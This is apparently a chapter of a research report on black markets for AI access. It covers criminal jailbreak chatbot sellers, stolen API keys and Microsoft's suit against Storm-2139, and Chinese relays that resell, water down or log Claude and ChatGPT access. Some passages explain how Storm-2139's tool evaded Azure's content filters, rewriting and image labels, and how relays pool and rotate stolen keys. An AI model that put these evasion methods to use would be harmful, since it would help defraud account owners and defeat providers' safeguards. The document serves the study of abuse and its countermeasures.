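Like the handbag spammer, the seller of a criminal chatbot depends on many suppliers, but most of them are ordinary companies. The service that ThreatDown examined ran on Google Cloud, used Cloudflare for protection, and took cryptocurrency through a payment firm that did no identity checks. Its operators bought access to AI models from xAI and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models. In 2023 one seller hosted a demonstration on Poe. The demonstration stayed up for at least eight months, even though it broke Poe's rules.

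Some of the criminals specialise. Prompt writers often work separately from sellers, though many seem to be hobbyists. The 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT belonged to 163 people, barely more than one each. Distribution was more concentrated, with one seller posting 11 of the 25 adverts in 2023. Other criminals supply stolen access to commercial models. Tom's Hardware, citing Google's report, notes that these services use so much AI that organisations with large allowances are attractive targets. The Record mentions some evidence that criminals were recruiting AI experts to make custom models.

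But one person can build and sell such a product mostly alone. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a forum member who posted a free jailbreaking tutorial in March 2026, told readers where to buy resold access, and by June had a packaged hacking product of his own. He gave the tutorial away to build a reputation. Few account merchants could have started so easily, because they needed thousands of internet addresses before they could sell anything.

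ThreatDown argues that this arrangement makes the services resilient, because Cloudflare can't tell what the traffic is for, the payment firm can't tell what was bought, and shutting the service down would take about a dozen separate complaints. This understates the power of the model's provider. xAI supplied the main model and received every request sent to it, so it had the best view of what customers were doing and could have stopped most of the service by closing one account. But the operators already had access to models from Mistral and Meta through OpenRouter, and could have switched customers to those the same day. The service would have continued, perhaps with a worse model.

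### What providers did, and what came back

Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023. Poe asked for the names of the offending chatbots, and FlowGPT never replied. By March 2024, 30 percent of the 125 offending chatbots on Poe had disappeared, leaving 87 still available, compared with a 14 percent drop on FlowGPT. Some chatbots disappear anyway, so FlowGPT's figure is a rough estimate of how many Poe would have lost without acting. The difference suggests that Poe removed perhaps one in six because of the report, though the researchers found no clear proof that it had removed any.

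The 2025 researchers told Hugging Face and five smaller sites about the uncensored models. Two of the smaller sites promised improvements, and the paper records no response from Hugging Face. Deleting the models from Hugging Face would have left a third of them available on at least one of the other sites. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a later ThreatDown count of 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their own developers had labelled as uncensored or similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Such models were therefore still easy to find, though the different counting method means the lower figure doesn't show a fall from the earlier count of 11,598.

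Google and xAI are among the companies whose commercial models sellers have jailbroken. Google says it disables the projects and accounts of people who misuse its models, but it doesn't say how many belonged to sellers or what those sellers did next. xAI has disclosed less. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks identified two services sold on a criminal forum, one running on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral. Neither company answered The Record's repeated requests for comment. A Cato researcher pointed out that xAI could look for the sellers' hidden instructions and cancel their access, but that Mistral couldn't, since anyone can download Mixtral and run it.

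A criminal chatbot was still running on Grok in August 2026, about eighteen months after the Grok-based service that Cato identified went on sale. xAI's rules, updated that month, prohibit jailbreaking and reselling the model's output, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company had not said whether it had acted against the accounts involved. xAI may have ignored the earlier service, or it may have closed that account and then failed to notice a new customer doing the same thing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

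Sellers have reused the WormGPT name for services built on other models. The original ran on a free model from the research group EleutherAI. Later services with the same or similar names used Mixtral, Grok and a smaller Mistral model, and Rapid7 found no code in common with the original. This looks more like newcomers replacing the original seller than the original seller moving to other models. But Rapid7 also reports that sellers rename their own services to avoid takedowns or escape a bad reputation, so some apparent newcomers may be old sellers. Nobody has followed one seller through an account closure to see how quickly the service returned, which model it then used, or whether its customers noticed the difference.

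## Stolen AI keys and Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Anyone who sells a chatbot built on a commercial model has to pay the model's provider, but a seller with a stolen API key can charge the usage to someone else's account. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with every request so that the provider knows which account to bill. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, compares it to a credit card number, because anyone who has the key can spend on the account.

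### How keys leak

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit against a group accused of selling this kind of access, describes a key for its Azure cloud service as 52 random letters and numbers. Nobody could guess one, but developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software to find them. Other keys leak through data breaches. Microsoft advises customers with live products to use a different sign-in system, or at least change their keys regularly, yet keys are the default for most Azure services.

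Thieves also steal logins to a company's whole cloud account. David reports in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) that stolen or exposed cloud credentials were the most common way in. In several cases, the victim had never used the cloud provider's AI service, and the thieves switched it on and ran up a bill within minutes or hours. One group set up a fake portal for AI users and persuaded visitors to paste in a login token, which let the thieves in without a password or a second check. Getting rid of API keys would therefore block only some of the ways thieves get in.

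A stolen AI key can be worth far more than a stolen streaming password, because the password gives access to one subscription, while the key can be used up to whatever limit the provider or the account's owner has set. The thief sells this usage, which the provider bills to the owner. Since each request costs the thief almost nothing, the thief can undercut nearly any price the provider charges.

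### From an estimate to actual bills

The claim that abuse of one account could cost its owner $46,000 a day comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company that coined the word "LLMjacking" for this kind of theft in 2024. It is a worst-case calculation. Amazon's cloud service let a customer process 500,000 tokens (small chunks of text) a minute with Claude 2, at an average of $0.016 per thousand. A thief who used the full allowance all day in four regions would run up

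500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

Nobody had lost that amount. The thieves in the attack that prompted the estimate were still checking what their stolen credentials could do and had not yet run any real queries.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published four months after the company began tracking these thefts, raised the estimated cost to more than $100,000 a day because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost more to use. By then, the company had also recorded thieves using stolen credentials to send more than 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July.

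Actual bills have since reached the estimate. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals as high as $1 million before the victim cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. These are the extremes among incidents serious enough for the victim to call in Google's Mandiant investigators, so a typical theft probably costs much less. A cloud provider may also agree to waive some of the charges, so the victim's loss could be smaller than the bill.

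### What buyers pay

The reported resale discount of 40 to 60 percent seems to come from *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report by the security company Pillar Security. The report describes a single marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attacks between December 2025 and January 2026, mostly by people looking for AI servers that companies had left open to the internet without a password, so much of the marketplace's supply probably came from unprotected servers. The discount is one seller's offer and doesn't establish a going rate for stolen keys.

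Google found a service that sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, and believes it ran on stolen keys. A heavy user who uses $600 worth of AI a month would pay $300 at a 50 percent discount, but $60 with this subscription.

Sugue reports that the service left one victim with almost $1 million in charges. The seller probably earned far less from that usage. If customers each used an average of $600 worth a month, the seller would have collected about $100,000 in subscriptions for $1 million of usage.

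No one has measured the effective price of stolen access. A single key can stop working at any moment, but sellers commonly pool many keys behind a relay, an arrangement Google calls an "LLM Mixer". When a key's owner notices the theft and cancels the key, the relay can switch to another, and the customer may not notice. The seller has to find a replacement, but the customer's effective price stays close to the list price as long as the supply of keys lasts.

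Some customers wanted forbidden outputs, and others wanted access they couldn't get legally. Sysdig could read what people did with the credentials it monitored, and about 95 percent was role-play, most of it sexual. Sellers also supplied people whom AI companies had banned and people in countries under sanctions. One user, a student at a Russian university, needed Claude for a project on a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. These records leave out the more careful thieves, who checked for request logging and avoided accounts that had it.

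### The group Microsoft sued

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Those customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft calls their group Storm-2139 and says they used OpenAI's DALL-E model on Azure to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

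Azure's filters check requests and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Azure also rewrites requests to make them safer. The group offered an app with a simple form for describing an image, and a relay that sent the request to Azure with a stolen key. According to Microsoft, the app tried to stop Azure from rewriting requests and told users when a filter had blocked one, which helped them work out what would get through. The system could also remove the hidden label that identified an image as AI-generated.

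The stolen key made this trial and error safe. When Azure detects repeated abuse, it warns the customer and may suspend the account. Here the customer was the company whose key the group had stolen, so it would get the warning, and the person making the images could switch to another key.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. The roles evidently overlapped, since Microsoft lists a man in Iran as a provider but says in its complaint that he controlled the app's source code. Microsoft doesn't publish the group's prices.

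The complaint also describes seven users, three of whom apparently made nothing that Microsoft prohibits. Those three may have wanted AI without paying Microsoft for it. If so, better filters would not have reduced their demand.

### The seizure and the reaction to it

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation, and unsealed the case in January 2025. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group's ability to run its service.

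Members began to speculate about who the unnamed defendants were, and someone posted what appeared to be one defendant's LinkedIn profile. Others published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers, blaming each other. One sender described a relay with more than 3,500 users and said the people behind it might have stolen millions of dollars from Azure, but had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

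On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the right to sue again. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of Storm-2139 to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

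Microsoft presents the group's reaction as evidence of deterrence. The emails show fear and distrust, which British police had also tried to create among booter customers with their fake sites. But frightened sellers may keep selling under new names, and Microsoft gives no figures for sales or stolen usage before and after the seizure.

Microsoft told the court that the abuse would have continued past September 2024 if it had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, a simpler measure than the lawsuit it filed about three months later. Replacing the keys protected the customers they had been stolen from, but Microsoft warned that the defendants would probably start again if they got more keys. The lawsuit was an attempt to protect the customers whose keys might be stolen next. Microsoft also alleged that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025.

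### A legal argument that could reach jailbreak sellers

Facebook's suit against the seller of LeadCloak relied on his having accepted its terms of service. Microsoft sued mainly under laws against hacking, racketeering and breaking the technical protection on copyrighted software, which apply whether or not the defendants agreed to any terms. The copyright law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, though it would have trouble collecting that from a defendant in Iran.

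In its copyright claim, Microsoft argues that its content filters are protected software, and that the defendants broke the law by getting round them as well as by using stolen keys. If a court accepted this, an AI company might be able to sue someone who sold filter-evasion tools without ever stealing a key. A judge could just as easily decide the case on the stolen keys alone, without ruling on the filters. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records the judge's permission to seize the website but no final outcome.

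### How replaceable the group was

Most efforts to stop jailbreaks target the prompts, by training the model to refuse them or filtering them out. Microsoft went after a website and the people behind it. Targeting the service has an advantage when customers are unskilled, because the group's app let people use stolen keys without writing code, and a customer who depended on it couldn't replace it just by rewording a prompt.

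Other sellers could replace it quite easily, however. Anyone could get the relay software, and Sysdig had found signs of what appears to be the same program in the attack it described in 2024. The defendant in Hong Kong had a version for Google's cloud, with what looked like stolen Google credentials, and two other defendants had versions that worked with several AI companies' services. If Microsoft shut such sellers out of Azure, they could send their customers' requests to a competitor. Microsoft had already seen Storm-1152, a group that sold accounts, rebuild after a similar seizure.

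Key theft continued elsewhere. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated was still open in late January 2026, a year after the seizure. That October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered research by the security firm Bitsight into a hacking tool that was sold on criminal forums and ran on stolen keys. The incidents Google described in November affected financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Google also saw thieves and resellers beginning to specialise, as account merchants and their suppliers had done.

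The later cases show that one successful seizure was not enough to make stolen access scarce. Microsoft itself describes this kind of disruption as "often continuous, not one-and-done". The cases don't show that Storm-2139 itself returned. The lawsuit may have ended the group's business while other sellers took its customers, or the members may have carried on under different names. The cases also come from companies that sell security products, and they don't show whether key theft would have grown faster without the lawsuit.

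Cutting off payments may work better against some sellers. The marketplace in Pillar's report accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so an investigator who bought access could report the receiving account to PayPal. When vDOS lost PayPal, few of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. A seller that already takes cryptocurrency would keep some of its business, but casual buyers looking for a cheap chatbot might well give up.

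Spending limits would work against sellers in any country, without a lawsuit. Google recommends that companies cap spending and restrict which models each key can use. Suppose a seller needs $100,000 worth of usage a day to serve its customers. One key with no limit might be enough, but if every key stopped at $1,000 a day, the seller would need 100 and would have to keep replacing them as their owners noticed. Limits are less useful when a thief controls the whole cloud account, because the thief may be able to raise them. Some of the intruders in Google's report had enough control to create their own accounts and keys.

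## Resold access to Claude and ChatGPT

Stolen keys are only one source of the AI access on sale. The largest AI evasion market measured so far runs through relays, and most of the known demand comes from China. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) gives three main reasons for buying: low prices, access from a blocked country, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Jailbreaking is not among them, and an honest relay returns whatever the provider sends, including refusals.

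The customers include scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a summary by the news agency IANS of a report by the South Korean newspaper The Chosun.

### Four layers

Lenhard, a software engineer who encountered this abuse at a company that routes requests to AI models, divides the trade into four layers. At the top, card merchants sell virtual payment cards designed to pass American and European billing checks, and account merchants register AI accounts in bulk. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea, adds that sellers top up the cards with a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. They also reuse email addresses and personal details from earlier cryptocurrency and online-shopping ventures. Other suppliers rent out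 foreign phone numbers or get accounts through identity checks.

Account pools form the second layer. A pool gathers dozens or hundreds of accounts, tracks each one's remaining usage, and moves traffic to another account when the provider flags one. The pool looks like a single account that never closes to the relay that buys from it. Pools also take in access from consumer products built on Claude or ChatGPT, since a request answered through one of these products is worth as much as one answered through an account.

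The relay is the retailer, with a Chinese-language website where customers pay by WeChat Pay or Alipay. It also sends invoices and answers complaints in chat groups. Many relays sell through agents, who keep 20 to 40 percent of what their customers spend, according to *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article from the technology outlet Tech Planet, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished. The end users are mostly developers and small companies, whose coding software works much as if they had an account with Anthropic.

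Many operators run both a pool and a relay, but there is independent evidence that some firms specialize. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports research by the security firm Team Cymru, which found that most of the relays it identified were running the same free program. The program's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access through relays, seven sell connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell AI accounts. Of the remaining two, one runs a delivery network built for relay traffic, and the other resells image and video generation. These firms evidently think it is worth paying to reach relay operators.

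### Two cents for a dollar of usage

Lenhard found a package on a price-comparison site for relays that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan:

425 yuan ÷ $3,333 = about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage

The package cost 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At roughly 7 yuan to the US dollar, that is a little under 2 cents, a discount of 98 percent. Lenhard's article gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which confuses yuan with dollars and swaps the amount spent with the usage received. At that rate, customers would be paying nearly eight times what Anthropic charges. A dollar spent on this package actually bought about $55 of usage. The article's other figures fit the corrected price. Of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks, the cheapest has a median discount of 97.8 percent and the tenth cheapest 94.1 percent.

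Most customers probably pay more than that package costs. Qian puts the usual Chinese rate at about 1 yuan per dollar of usage, almost eight times as much. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70 to 90 percent at services that advertise on forums and Telegram and take cryptocurrency. According to *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026), brokers who resell start-ups' unused credits charge even more.

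| Offer | Price per $1 of official usage | Discount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package of Anthropic credit | about 2 cents | 98% | Lenhard |
| Relay selling at 0.18 yuan per dollar | about 2.6 cents | 97% | 华尔街见闻 |
| Usual Chinese rate | about 14 cents | 86% | Qian |
| Services paid in cryptocurrency | 10 to 30 cents | 70–90% | Kirk |
| Brokers of unused credits | 20 to 70 cents | 30–80% | Lenhard |

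These are list prices, and relays track usage themselves. Their standard software deducts credit at the provider's price times a multiplier that the operator sets. If a relay sells $100 of credit for 13 yuan but applies a multiplier of two to Claude's best model, the customer gets only $50 of usage, which doubles the real price. A 98 percent discount is therefore an upper limit until someone checks how quickly the balance runs down.

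### How sellers get access so cheaply

New accounts often come with free credit, and Qian reports that merchants register in bulk to collect the $5 Anthropic gives new users. Small trials can't easily explain the lowest relay prices, however. If each $5 trial required one phone verification code, at the average British price of 10 cents, the code alone would cost 2 cents per dollar of usage, as much as the cheapest relays charge.

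Larger grants of free credit could explain resellers' prices. Kirk describes a relay that ran on $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service. At that size, a 10-cent verification code would add only a tenth of a cent to the cost of each dollar of credit. A configuration error revealed that the relay had nearly 900 active users. Another seller attributed its prices to start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. Kirk says that sellers use bots to register large numbers of fake accounts and pool the credits.

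At one AI video company that offered free trials, Kirk's team recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in one month from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. By contrast, the merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts in 2013 used a different address for most registrations. Kirk doesn't report how many of the sign-ups succeeded, but either the attackers were careless or the company did little to limit sign-ups from one address.

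Real start-ups sell credits too. A company that received more than it can use may sell the rest to a broker at a discount. One broker Lenhard contacted offered $100,000 of usage a day and supplied a connection through a server instead of keys, which suggests the broker was drawing on pooled credits. Other sites advertise a flat 40 percent discount, which they attribute to bulk buying. Lenhard doubts this because, in his experience, only a provider's largest customers get such terms. He roughly estimates that sellers were offering tens of millions of credits, presumably in dollars, across the sites and forums he looked at.

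Resellers also get access through subscriptions. A Claude Max plan costs $200 a month however much of its allowance the subscriber uses, and the same usage would cost far more through the API. In an example from 华尔街见闻, a seller splits one plan among 20 people who each pay $50, bringing in $1,000 for an outlay of $200. Each customer pays a quarter of the plan's price for a twentieth of its allowance, but this can still be cheaper than using the API. If the full allowance would cost $5,000 at API prices, for example, each $50 share would cost $250 through the API. The seller can also count on customers who don't use their full share. According to the same article, 90 percent of people who buy a 199-yuan package never use it up.

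The seller's profit depends on how long each account survives. If Anthropic closed every account after six days, the seller would need five a month, and at $200 each they would cost as much as the $1,000 the seller takes in. If each account lasted 15 days, the seller would need only two and would make a $600 profit. Detection therefore has to be fast as well as accurate to make reselling unprofitable.

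Some sellers use payment fraud to get access for almost nothing. They use stolen cards, dispute charges on their own cards after using the service, or use prepaid cards with a fixed limit. Qian thinks it would be hard to establish how much of the supply comes from fraud. 华尔街见闻 reports that some access also comes from employees at large technology firms with very cheap or unlimited usage, who connect their work API keys to their own relays.

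As providers tightened their controls, some resellers also set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS. These contracts take more effort to set up than a batch of fake accounts, but a shell company can use the models far more before anyone becomes suspicious.

Competition has pushed prices down as well. An AI trainer quoted by 华尔街见闻 says margins above 50 percent were possible a few months earlier, but a relay buying through proper channels could now expect about 30 percent. Some newcomers closed within a week. Others earned more by charging beginners for lessons in running a relay. One well-known entrepreneur who launched a relay in May 2026 claimed to be spending at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a day to subsidise customers. A relay that sells below cost may therefore be trying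 to win market share, not committing fraud.

### Repackaging what is already free

Some people pay nothing because they use open-source projects that repackage AI companies' free access. Hou and colleagues found 513 such projects. Their study excludes projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, such as pooled Max accounts.

The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 AI services. More than half of the projects used at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT websites. DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese, and people in China can use them without a relay, so the attraction of those two, at least, must be free usage that works inside other software.

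On 19 percent of the routes, the project could choose or rotate between accounts, so somebody with ten free accounts can combine their daily allowances. Commercial account pools do the same on a larger scale.

Most users depend on a few projects. The ten most popular had 89 percent of all the stars, which are public bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Removing those projects would be less effective than this concentration suggests, because the code is public and 90 of the projects already shared parts of their development history with another. Providers have a better chance of breaking the software by changing the format of the messages their own websites and apps send, which it imitates on 83 percent of the routes. Websites once defeated CAPTCHA-solving software in much the same way. Here, though, a volunteer who repairs a popular project repairs it for all its users, and nobody has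 to recover the cost.

### How many relays there are

안 gives The Information's estimate as several thousand to tens of thousands of sellers in China. IANS mentions only tens of thousands.

Team Cymru counted servers instead. Markovic reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The company kept searching and would have found more relays even if the market hadn't grown, so the two figures don't show that it grew sevenfold. They also don't measure the number of sellers, because one operator may run several servers, and someone may set one up to share a subscription with friends.

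The count could also be too low, because Team Cymru's scan may have missed many relays that run other software. Of the first 10,867 relays, 99 percent ran one of two closely related programs. Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran one of two other programs, and *Real Money, Fake Models* traced 11 of the 17 services in its sample to the same family as those two.

The first batch was spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of it. A hosting company that expelled all its relays would therefore remove at most about 1,200, and their operators could rent servers elsewhere. One program ran 87 percent of the relays, but developers have made more than 8,000 copies of it. Relay operators could replace a hosting company or the program more easily than spam sellers could replace a bank.

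Traffic gives a rough idea of how much people use these relays. In one cluster of 304 relays, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days, an average of about 3.5 gigabytes each, equivalent to several thousand novels. This average may overstate how much new material each person sent, because coding software resends the same files as a conversation continues and a whole office can share one address.

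Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could fit the large-scale automated querying used for distillation, but it couldn't read the requests to check. Programmers who submit a long file to get a three-line correction would also upload much more than they download.

### What buyers receive

When a customer chooses Claude's best model, the relay's operator can send some or all of the work to a cheaper model and label the answers with the expensive model's name. Chinese users call this watering down, and notice it mainly when the answers to hard questions get worse.

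*Real Money, Fake Models*, published in March 2026, is the best-known test. Its researchers searched the published code of papers from two machine-learning conferences for requests to unofficial relays. Of 92 projects that used commercial models, 21 had used at least one relay. By tracing these through other code, they identified 17 relays in all and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. These papers may therefore report results from models other than the ones they name.

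The researchers tested three of the relays in depth, choosing them for popularity and range. (Qian and 안 both describe an audit of all 17.) On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent when they used it directly and about 37 percent through each relay. The similar scores might mean the three relays shared a supplier, but the researchers couldn't see who supplied any of them.

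A second test compared each service's replies to specially chosen questions with the known response patterns of different models. Of 24 model connections at the three relays, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official version. A failure is good evidence that something had changed, but it identifies the replacement only when the replies match another model's. Fifteen of the 17 relays had no identifiable company behind them, so a customer who discovered a substitution would have had nobody to sue. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

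Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models and compared cheap relays with more expensive ones. They bought access to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both from 20 relays. Ten charged less than 95 percent of the official price, and ten charged about the official price or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, then asked each question five times.

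Seven of the ten cheap relays were flagged for behaving differently from the official service, as were two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the link with price is likely but unproven. Two cheap relays got about 41 percent of the Claude questions right, compared with at least 99 percent for the official model.

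A relay may also do badly on the test for reasons other than substitution. It may add its own instructions to each request or use different settings, and one connection did badly mainly because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests. Passing the test also proves little. When the researchers mixed real answers with substitutes, they always detected Claude Haiku when it replaced a quarter of either model's answers. At the same level, they detected GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, in only 4 percent of trials, so an operator who substitutes a close relative for one request in four would usually go undetected.

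Quality also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed again, three recovered and two failed for the first time. One of those two charged the full official price. Some of its wrong answers implied that recent events hadn't happened yet, which suggests that some of its traffic went to an older model.

Both studies are limited guides to the Chinese market. Wu and colleagues bought only from relays with English websites that took cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. A relay that charges 95 percent of the official price has little in common with one that charges 2 percent. The only figure for Chinese relays comes from a website that tests them, whose own data, cited in the article that 华尔街见闻 republished, showed that about 60 percent of the relays it had checked for Claude were watered down. People are more likely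 to test a relay they already distrust, so the true share may be lower.

### Inflated bills and hidden cheating

Relays can also overcharge customers while supplying the model they asked for. Five of the relays Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one short question, the official count was 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays marked most of these as cached, which means the provider had already processed the same text and charges less for it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, the input for that question cost about 17 times what it should have, enough to cancel a 90 percent discount. The same surplus would add little to the cost of a 100,000-token coding request.

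The surplus could come from instructions the relay added or from false accounting. Wu and colleagues could check it against an account balance at only one of the five relays, and that relay had charged for the surplus.

Some extra usage is accidental. Qian points out that when a relay keeps switching accounts, it loses the benefit of cached text, because the whole conversation is processed again at full price on the new account. A buyer who pays a low rate per token can then use a surprisingly large number of tokens.

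Merchants of social media accounts also cheated, but customers could usually find out. A dead account failed at the first login, and a duplicate showed up on the list. A Twitter merchant could secretly resell an account only until the password was changed. Cheating by a relay is harder to detect, because the relay almost always returns a plausible answer, and checking that answer properly requires an official account, which many of its customers can't get.

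This weakens the usual check on cheating, a seller's need to keep regular customers. Customers can easily see a relay's price and whether it is working, and Qian notes that public lists rank relays on those two things. A relay that cuts its price by serving a weaker model may therefore move up the list. The testing websites are meant to make quality visible too, but Wu and colleagues found that the public descriptions of the sites they reviewed gave too little evidence to judge the sites' accuracy.

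Customers might stay anyway because the effective price can still be low. Suppose a relay charges 14 cents per dollar of usage and sends only half of the requests to the real model. Each dollar of genuine usage then costs 28 cents, still far below the official price. If only a tenth of the requests reach the real model, the cost rises to $1.40, and a customer in a supported country would do better to pay Anthropic. This calculation treats every substituted answer as worthless, which overstates the loss for someone who only wanted a simple email and understates it for a researcher or programmer, who can't tell which answers to discard.

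Customers pay in advance, and 华尔街见闻 reports that some operators disappear with the deposits, either when sales peak or after a provider closes many accounts at once. A relay may also drop customers who put its accounts at risk. One relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after the model refused a request. The relay's reasons are unknown, but an operator whose own account may be suspended has good reason to avoid customers who seek forbidden outputs.

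### Customers' data

The relay can keep a copy of everything a customer sends through it. For a programmer, that may include a company's source code, a description of the problem and a solution that worked, all of which is valuable for training another model.

Customers may also expose data to each other. A user quoted by 华尔街见闻 found that a shared account could retrieve files other customers had uploaded. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another leak. When a long request begins with the same text as an earlier one, providers reuse the work they did on that text and report the reuse in the bill. A customer on a shared provider account can therefore send a text they suspect someone else has sent, and check the reported usage to see whether it was sent before.

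Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five leaked in this way when customers shared credentials. The snooper usually has to guess a long passage exactly, although in one controlled test the researchers recovered eight successive tokens of a text they had planted. They estimate that keeping customers' private text separate would raise costs by about 2 percent.

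For most of 2026 it was unclear whether relays sold what they collected. Qian reported claims by Chinese developers that relays offered cheap access to attract users and that the logs were the real business, but she found no proof of systematic sales. In the Tech Planet article that 华尔街见闻 republished, a partner in the relay-testing website said many operators had been approached by potential buyers, mainly people interested in distillation. He believed most relays kept no logs because they knew selling them was illegal.

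The first specific accusation came in September, when, 안 reports, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI company SenseTime of buying records of Claude conversations from a data vendor and using them for distillation. The conversations came from people who had used relays. Anthropic also accused another company, MiniMax, of running a relay through a separate business that concealed the connection. The relay sold Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. 안 discloses that he helps MiniMax sell in South Korea.

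AI companies can buy model access from a relay as well as its logs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, laboratories barred from using Claude reach it through commercial services that resell access. 안 writes that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

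In a reversal of the usual substitution, Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the chatbot Kimi, secretly sent some of its users' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly did this about 300,000 times in ten days through 5,380 accounts. This would have given users a better model than they had asked for, while letting Moonshot collect real questions paired with Claude's answers.

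A very low price is not evidence that a relay sells its logs, though log sales may well add to its profit. 安 concludes from the SenseTime case that sellers make up their losses on cheap access by selling data, and Qian argues that a price of 5 or 10 percent of the official one requires it. Prices reported by 华尔街见闻 suggest otherwise. One relay bought 100 million tokens for 10 yuan and sold them for 36 yuan. At its rate of 0.18 yuan per dollar of usage, those tokens were worth $200 at official prices, so the relay was selling at a 97 percent discount and still kept more than 70 percent of the revenue before any income from selling data. Its supplier charged less than a cent per dollar of usage, which fraud, stolen keys or large free credits could explain.

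## What bans and identity checks did to the resale market

Anthropic has repeatedly added controls to keep Claude out of China and other unsupported countries, but resellers still sell it there. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of prices, account lifetimes or sales for any of these controls. The evidence is mostly what Anthropic says it did, what sellers offered next, and a few figures that happen to date from either side of a change.

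### Country blocks and sign-up checks

Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that its absence spurred the growth of Chinese models. Some of the blocked demand therefore went to Chinese suppliers, which a count of relays would not include.

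Other users disguise their location. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. She herself uses Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. Singapore also has many software and finance companies, so its ranking doesn't show how much of the use comes from China.

Anthropic also asks new customers for a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. Sellers supply all three, while a relay's customers need none of them and can pay in yuan through WeChat Pay or Alipay. The card requirement probably explains part of the relays' appeal, since most people in China find a foreign card harder to get than a verification code, which costs ten cents.

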